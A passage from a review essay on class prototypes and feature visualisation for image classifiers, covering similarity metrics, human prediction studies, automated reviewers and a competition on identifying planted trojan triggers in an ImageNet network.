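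On the normalised scale, these means correspond to scores of about 1.4 and 1.6, so the prototypes score better than real photographs. In 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1, the prototypes were also closer than photographs to the class average, as measured by the size of the differences between activations.

The method also did better than an implementation of the Fourier method on the three classes for which Tagade and Rumbelow show both. Its correlations on ResNet-18 were 0.61 for "mosquito net", 0.53 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.54 for "flute", compared with 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31 for the Fourier method. They attribute the lower figures to the Fourier representation. If they are right, the technique that Olah and colleagues used to reduce visible noise also makes the network process the image less like a natural one.

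A prototype can score above 1 without being more realistic than a photograph, because Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with an average, not with other individual images as Geirhos and colleagues did. Every photograph has peculiarities that move it away from the average, and a prototype can lack them. Suppose that each photograph's activations equal the class average plus independent deviations, and that both parts vary equally across units. Each photograph would then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the average. An image that exactly reproduced the average activations would have a correlation of 1, even though no photograph produces those activations.

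Normalisation also makes small differences look large. Photographs of other classes have a correlation of about 0.4 with the class average, only 0.09 or 0.10 lower than for photographs of the right class. The standard deviations are 0.05 to 0.07. In Tagade and Rumbelow's unnormalised plots, the three curves separate clearly only near the end of the network.

They had also used path similarity to choose their settings. They tried 125 combinations of random scaling, rotation and shifting on the "goldfish" class in ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest score. This makes a good score weaker evidence, but still some evidence, because goldfish was not among the 11 test classes and the method also did well on Inception-V1. The five best combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564, so the choice among them mattered little. However, the winning combination would be a poor choice for digits because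 it includes rotations of up to 180 degrees, which can turn a 6 into a 9.

### Predictions tested on photographs

Tagade and Rumbelow also tested predictions based on their prototypes. The ResNet-18 prototype of "academic gown" prominently shows a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs for each group from the internet. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent for lighter-skinned and 60 per cent for darker-skinned people, and the average probability of "academic gown" was 0.62 and 0.54 respectively.

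The face is much fainter in the prototype of "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, than in that of "academic gown". This difference led to the prediction that the network would often mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was also visible. In a test on mortarboard photographs without any gowns, accuracy was 92.3 per cent when no face was visible and 70.5 per cent when one was, while the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

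Both predictions were correct, but the evidence for the mortarboard prediction is stronger. With 50 photographs per group, the difference in accuracy for gowns is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The number of photographs is also uncertain, because 72.5 per cent of 50 is not a whole number. Tagade and Rumbelow do not report how many mortarboard photographs they used, but with about 40 in each group, a difference of 22 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. They also found that lighter-skinned people were overrepresented in the ImageNet training photographs. Neither experiment compared these predictions with predictions based on other kinds of prototype, or with those of people who had seen no prototypes.

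A competition provided a stricter test, because its organisers knew the right answers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an ImageNet network with planted faults called trojans, which make it assign images containing a certain trigger to a particular class. Contestants had to guess four secret triggers, all everyday objects: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

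With Prototype Generation, contestants correctly guessed the spoon, carrot and chair triggers. They mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree, even though it was the most reliable trigger. It caused the intended error in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 18 to 32 per cent for the others. Guessing three arbitrary objects correctly is good evidence that a prototype can reveal how a classifier will treat photographs, including ones an ordinary test set would not contain. But the contestants knew that each of these classes had a trigger, which someone checking an unfamiliar classifier would not know.

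Maximising the logit tended to hide the triggers behind stronger features that the network had learned from ordinary photographs, so the researchers also had to use a different objective and add a term that rewarded variety among the images. Even then, the stronger features tended to dominate, which the researchers warn may make the method hard to use for finding trojans at scale. An ordinary prototype may therefore show the main features of a class but miss a rarer one that matters in practice.

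The competition offers no evidence that avoiding a decoder was an advantage. One team fine-tuned an image generator and guessed all four triggers. Another used a diffusion model to redraw its estimate of each trigger and guessed three. A method that produced words instead of pictures also found all four. But the searches differed in more than the decoder. According to Casper and colleagues, both teams that used generators looked for something that would make the classifier assign other images to the target class, and they penalised results that resembled that class.

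### What path similarity can show about decoded prototypes

Decoded prototypes have a built-in advantage in the path similarity test. Geirhos and colleagues note that photographs which strongly activate a unit would pass, because they are natural images. A decoded digit that is nearly indistinguishable from a real one should pass for the same reason, even if the decoder supplied all of its features. The decoded average code g(z̄), which does not depend on the classifier, might pass too. Testing that picture alongside the prototype would be a useful control. If both get the same score, the score is not evidence of what the classifier contributed.

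Geirhos and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient, and give an example similar to that of the lawn mower and the grass around it. If a unit responds only to grass, but every cow in the training photographs is on grass, a visualisation of a realistic cow on grass would pass the test, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

The test is even less informative for methods that match activations, such as VITAL, because their objective already partly rewards high path similarity. Görgün and colleagues compared generated images and photographs of five dog breeds by their activations in the network's second-to-last layer. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed. DeepInversion's images also fell among the right photographs, but it was hard to recognise a dog in them, so similar processing in a late layer does not make an image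 interpretable.

*Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) defines two related kinds of fidelity for synthetic images used to test other systems. An image has output-value fidelity if some real image produces nearly the same output, and latent-feature fidelity if some real image produces nearly the same activations in every selected layer. Static that a digit classifier labels "3" with near certainty can easily meet the first condition, but to meet the second, its activations would have to be close to those of one particular real 3 in all of those layers. The second condition is stricter than an average correlation. A prototype showing an uncommon way of writing a digit could still meet it, but so could a training image copied by a decoder.

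Another approach is to mix a synthetic image gradually with a real one and measure how the output changes. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) does this for image encoders, starting from white canvases with a few optimised marks that an encoder rates as very similar to a target. As a real image of the target is mixed in, the similarity often drops sharply and recovers only once the real image dominates. The paper concludes that an encoder can reach a high similarity through two separate mechanisms, one for sparse marks and one for natural images.

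The same experiment would be easy to run with a digit classifier and its prototype for 7. If the probability of "7" collapsed halfway between the prototype and a real 7, the prototype would be a poor guide to nearby images. This cannot happen in a linear classifier, because the difference between two classes' logits changes at a constant rate from one image to the other. A fair comparison would also mix pairs of real 7s, since an overlay of two different 7s is itself an unusual image.

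### Classes with several typical forms

Even a prototype that passes all these tests can lead a reader to predict the classifier's behaviour wrongly if the class has more than one typical form. Some people write a 4 with an open top and others with a closed one. If a classifier's highest logit for "4" is 12 among open 4s and 11 among closed ones, a search that finds the overall maximum returns an open 4. A reader who sees only that prototype might expect the classifier to reject closed 4s, although it recognises them almost equally well.

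Averaging does not solve the problem, because the average of open and closed 4s has a faint closing stroke, like the half-faded bar on the decoded 7. The network's average activations over both forms may also match neither form. This is a weakness of comparing prototypes with a class average, as Tagade and Rumbelow do, because a mixture of the two forms could score higher than a good example of either.

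*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, describes a single prototype as a bottleneck for classes that vary a lot, and reports a gradual shift towards several per class. To get several prototypes from an ordinary classifier, one can start separate searches from different kinds of training image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* did this for the ImageNet class "grocery store", whose training photographs include rows of apples, artichokes and oranges, and produced a separate picture for each kind of produce. Some pictures looked so much like their produce that the network ranked a class such as "apple" first and "grocery store" second. This suggests that the network may also label a real photograph of a shop's apple display "apple", which a prototype optimised for near certainty in "grocery store" would not reveal.

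The alternative used in the competition rewards variety among images computed together and does not require training photographs. But because any difference increases the reward, it can also produce differences not found in real images. Researchers could check each picture by finding real images with similar activations and seeing whether the classifier treats them as the picture suggests. More pictures still would not guarantee accurate predictions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and behave very differently even close to them.

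## What people can and cannot judge by looking at prototypes

The theorems do not settle whether prototypes help people predict what an ordinary trained classifier will do, but experiments with people can test this. Researchers have given participants three different tasks: naming what a picture shows, rating how clear it is, and predicting how the network will respond to an image they have not seen before.

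In a naming task, the right answer is the class label, and a rating has no right answer. In a prediction task, the right answer comes from the network, so this is the only task where an unfaithful picture leads people to make mistakes. For example, the decoded average code of the 3s does not depend on the classifier, yet people would name it correctly and probably rate it as very clear.

A prediction task also depends on whether people can read the picture, so a poor result does not show whether the picture was unfaithful or merely confusing. A good result may come from general knowledge instead of the picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, therefore defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

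utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Many user studies of synthesised images don't measure this. For example, the first VITAL study by Görgün and colleagues tested matching and naming, and Zhou and colleagues had raters judge clarity. Szokalski and Modrzejewski relied on inspecting their pictures, and said there is still no accepted metric for human interpretability.

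### Synthetic images compared with photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of how well people predict activations inside an image classifier. The network was Inception-V1, trained on ImageNet. In each trial, people saw reference images that activated one channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

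The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were more confident with photographs and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between laypeople and participants familiar with such networks. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs. These figures are more relevant to class prototypes, which are often single pictures.

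So synthetic images helped, but less than photographs that anyone can find by running the network on a dataset. Defenders of synthetic images could reply that this task doesn't test the main advantage of these images, which is that they separate what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The study had 323 online participants, each of whom saw only one of five kinds of reference. Zimmermann and Borowski also did the task as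 experts.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The uncertainty for online participants is 3 to 4 percentage points; the paper's abstract gives the first figure as 68 ± 4 per cent. Synthetic images improved predictions by 7 or 8 points over no images but were no better than photographs. People without references did better than chance because covering the main object usually reduces the activation most. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was correct 63 per cent of the time.

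The test is limited because a square of fixed size cannot cover exactly an eye, and because the channels were inside the network, whereas a class prototype represents an output. The newer MACO prototypes helped people in a similar test by Fel and colleagues, which used class outputs. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence that the older method has no advantage over photographs, but it does not show that every synthesised image is uninformative.

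### Harder questions and a flaw in the test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first experiment to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs again helped participants more than synthetic images did. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50's synthetic images significantly more useful, which supports the case for changing the classifier, but they were still less useful than photographs.

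The earlier tests had used the photographs with the most extreme activations. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the 2023 task slightly harder by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with photographs. This is a serious problem for using prototypes to predict ordinary behaviour, because most images a classifier receives produce far less extreme activations.

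Even the good results on the easier task may be too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with a control. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. People were still right 60 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54 per cent for a vision transformer. Without knowing what the unit responds to, they could eliminate the photograph that resembled the weak references. The main experiment by Borowski and colleagues also included weak references, so part of its 82 per cent may come from elimination. The covered-photograph test used only strong references, so it avoids this shortcut.

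Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two open tasks. People either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers, including newer general-purpose models such as DINOv3 and SigLIP. On a scale where random clicking scores 50, the ordinary ImageNet classifier of comparable size scored 86, and the four general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80. The features came from sparse autoencoders. People saw a synthetic MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the study cannot show how much the synthetic image contributed.

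Ratings are a poor substitute for predictions because people can find a feature easy to understand and still misunderstand it. When people described features, their average confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 also had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

### AI models as reviewers

Human studies are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates the rating task by scoring how easy it is to see what a feature's example images have in common. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the choice between two photographs in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their program compares each test photograph with the references using DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people,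 and picks the one more like the strong references.

Scores based on DreamSim had a correlation of 0.98 with human scores across networks and 0.80 across individual units, where noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect method to about 0.82. In a new experiment with 236 people, the units rated hardest by this method were also the hardest for the participants. This makes the method a good substitute for people on that task. But DreamSim uses no information about the network under study and only compares how images look. Its success suggests that people, too, may do the task mostly by matching appearances.

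A language model that accepts images could instead look at a prototype and judge an explanation of it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 such models whether answers to questions about images were right, with and without an explanation. The models rejected 42 per cent of wrong answers shown alone, but only 30 per cent of the same answers shown with a plausible explanation. With explanations, they also rejected fewer correct answers, so the main effect was to make them more willing to accept any answer. The study did not test prototypes, but a similar problem could arise if a model judged the written reports that Carnemolla and colleagues generate from their class images.

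Studies of language systems provide similar evidence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model to predict another model's answers and found that rewriting explanations more fluently brought only very small gains. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for features could be surprisingly similar in trained networks and networks with random weights. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in the evaluation data that can inflate such scores. *ConSim* (2025) also uses language models to make predictions, and presents this as an approximation to human studies, not a replacement for them.

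AI reviewers are more useful when someone tests their conclusions on new images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for 643 neurons in the visual system of macaque monkeys:

1. Run 1.2 million photographs through a computer model of the neuron, and select the 15 with the highest responses and the 15 with the lowest.
2. Ask an AI model to describe in words what drives or suppresses the neuron.
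3. Generate new images from that description.
4. Measure the responses of the computer model to the new images.

The new images produced a response above the 95th percentile of responses to photographs in more than 96 per cent of neurons. Random photographs did so in only 10 per cent. The result depends on how well the computer model imitates the neurons. Researchers studying an image classifier could run the fourth step on the classifier itself.

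### Finding planted faults

Guessing the secret triggers was only one part of the SaTML competition. In the other part, the entrants knew the planted triggers and had to produce pictures or captions that would help other people identify them. There were 12 triggers, four of each kind:

- patches pasted into the image, such as a smiley emoji that made the network output "bullfrog";
- styles applied to the whole image, such as an elephant-skin texture for "ice cream";
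- everyday objects, such as a fork for "cicada".

Each competition entry supplied ten pictures or captions for each trigger, and 100 people tried to identify the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. In an earlier study with the same triggers, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time using the best of nine methods, which is about what one would expect if they recognised the trigger in 42 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest. One of the competition entries, a fine-tuned image generator, set a new record.

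This is close to a prediction task, because the organisers knew which feature would cause the error. Across the earlier study and the competition, several methods helped people find the patches and objects, but styles remained difficult. Casper and colleagues judged a different entry's pictures the most realistic, so realism did not decide the result either. That entry searched for a trigger, used CLIP to describe it, and then used a diffusion model to redraw it. If the description is wrong, the method can produce a convincing picture of the wrong object.

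The least successful of the five entries that looked for the secret triggers identified only the spoon. For "punching bag", it guessed boxing gloves, but the trigger was a potted plant. A classifier could plausibly associate gloves with punching bags, so the guess may reflect something the network had learned. A picture can therefore accurately show what a network associates with a class and still mislead someone looking for a fault.

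### Prototypes tied to real recordings

Some prototype networks show real examples instead of synthetic pictures. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) does this for electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The network learns recurring patterns, its prototypes, from recordings without diagnoses, and an algorithm then assigns them to diagnoses. The method then replaces each prototype with the code of the most similar segment in the training recordings for that diagnosis. A reviewer therefore sees a real segment without needing a decoder, and the network compares new recordings with the code of that same segment.

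Seven final-year medical students reviewed 20 cases covering four diagnoses without knowing which model a prototype came from. For comparison, they reviewed prototypes from a network that had learned them directly from labelled recordings.

| Question | ProtoSSL | Learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prototype a good example of the diagnosis? | 91.4% yes | 66.4% yes |
| Do the prototype and the patient's recording match convincingly? | 82.9% yes | 67.9% yes |

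The reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest that this test can give with seven people, so all seven must have preferred ProtoSSL on both questions. But the students only gave ratings and did not have to predict anything. Song and colleagues also used only cases that both networks had classified correctly, so the study could not show whether the students would notice a misleading match.

The network with the less popular prototypes was the better classifier. It scored 0.900, compared with 0.881 for the version of ProtoSSL in the review, on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks patients with a condition above those without it (1 is perfect). Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels may select patterns that are useful for classification but less typical of the diagnosis. If so, a reviewer who rejected a prototype for looking atypical could be rejecting an accurate account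 of what the network uses.

Prototypes that are real recordings are realistic and contain nothing added by a decoder. However, a student looking at a recording still cannot tell which of its features the network compares, or how much the comparison counts towards each diagnosis. In ProtoSSL, a diagnosis's own prototypes consistently got more weight than the others, but Song and colleagues learned this from the weights, not from the students.

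### Why the picture alone cannot reveal a mismatch

In the digit network of Li and colleagues, the class weights turn distances from the prototypes into logits but play no part in drawing the prototypes' pictures. Replacing all of these weights could therefore change how the network classifies digits without changing the pictures.

Reviewers who see the same pictures before and after such a change have no reason to answer differently. If the two versions classify a digit differently, the reviewers' prediction must therefore be wrong for at least one version. For example, looking at the clear "0" would not reveal that its weights favour "others". The same applies to prototypes found by activation maximisation, because two classifiers can share a prototype and treat other images differently.

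Adding reviewers doesn't help, because they all see the same picture. If they agree, that shows the picture is easy to read. Expertise in digits or neural networks doesn't help either, unless the experts also get information about this particular network.

### Reviewing one digit prototype

One of the 15 prototypes in Li and colleagues' network looks like a 2. A reviewer who sees only the picture would call it a 2, probably rate it as clear, and expect the network to treat digits close to it as evidence for "2".

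That expectation is wrong. Resembling this "2" raises the logit for "7" more than the logit for "2", because the class weight for "7" (−4.82) is more strongly negative than the one for "2" (−2.69). If an image's squared distance to the prototype falls from 2 to 0.2 while its distances to the other prototypes stay the same, the logit for "7" rises by 8.7 and the logit for "2" by only 4.8. The weights determine which classes gain from closeness, but the network's final output depends on all 15 distances.

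The nearest real examples show whether the picture fairly represents the digits near the prototype. To find them, one encodes the training digits and displays the dozen closest to the prototype, each with its label and the network's output. If they are all 2s that the network classifies as "2", the picture accurately shows what lies near the prototype, and other prototypes must outweigh this prototype's contribution to "7". If 2s and 7s are mixed, the prototype probably represents a shape that both share, as Li and colleagues suspect, and the decoder shows only one version of it. If they are mostly 7s, the picture is misleading. But real examples don't show which strokes matter, because a whole digit contains many features.

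Making the picture without the decoder helps to separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's. One searches over pixels for an image whose code is as close as possible to the prototype, using only a weak prior such as total variation. If the strokes of a 2 appear, they are unlikely to come from the decoder. If an image like static gets equally close, those strokes are not needed to get a code that close, and the decoded picture shows only one of many images that have similar codes. This would not make the decoded picture wrong about real digits, since handwritten digits do not look like static. For an ordinary classifier whose prototype came from a search over codes, the pixel search is standard activation maximisation.

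The last addition is a control with a randomised classifier. Researchers use such controls for heatmaps, and *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) reports that some methods produced maps that may be unrelated to what the network had learned. In this prototype network, randomising the trained encoder or the class weights would leave the picture unchanged, because the decoder uses only the stored code. A more informative control is to freeze an encoder with random weights, train everything else as usual, and decode the new prototypes. If they are digits as sharp as the original prototypes, sharpness is no evidence of what the original encoder learned. If they are worse, training the encoder contributed something to the picture, though the control does not show which strokes it affected.

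After that, the reviewers and a second group who have seen none of this material should predict how the network will classify a set of digits. Good choices are digits that the network misclassifies, mixed with similar ones that it gets right, and edited digits, such as a 7 with a tail added to make it look more like this prototype. Ordinary test digits would be a poor choice because the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, so anyone who predicts the true digit will almost always be right.

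The test also needs enough answers. In a 2021 study, synthetic images raised online participants' accuracy from 60 to 67 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need to give about 740 independent answers.
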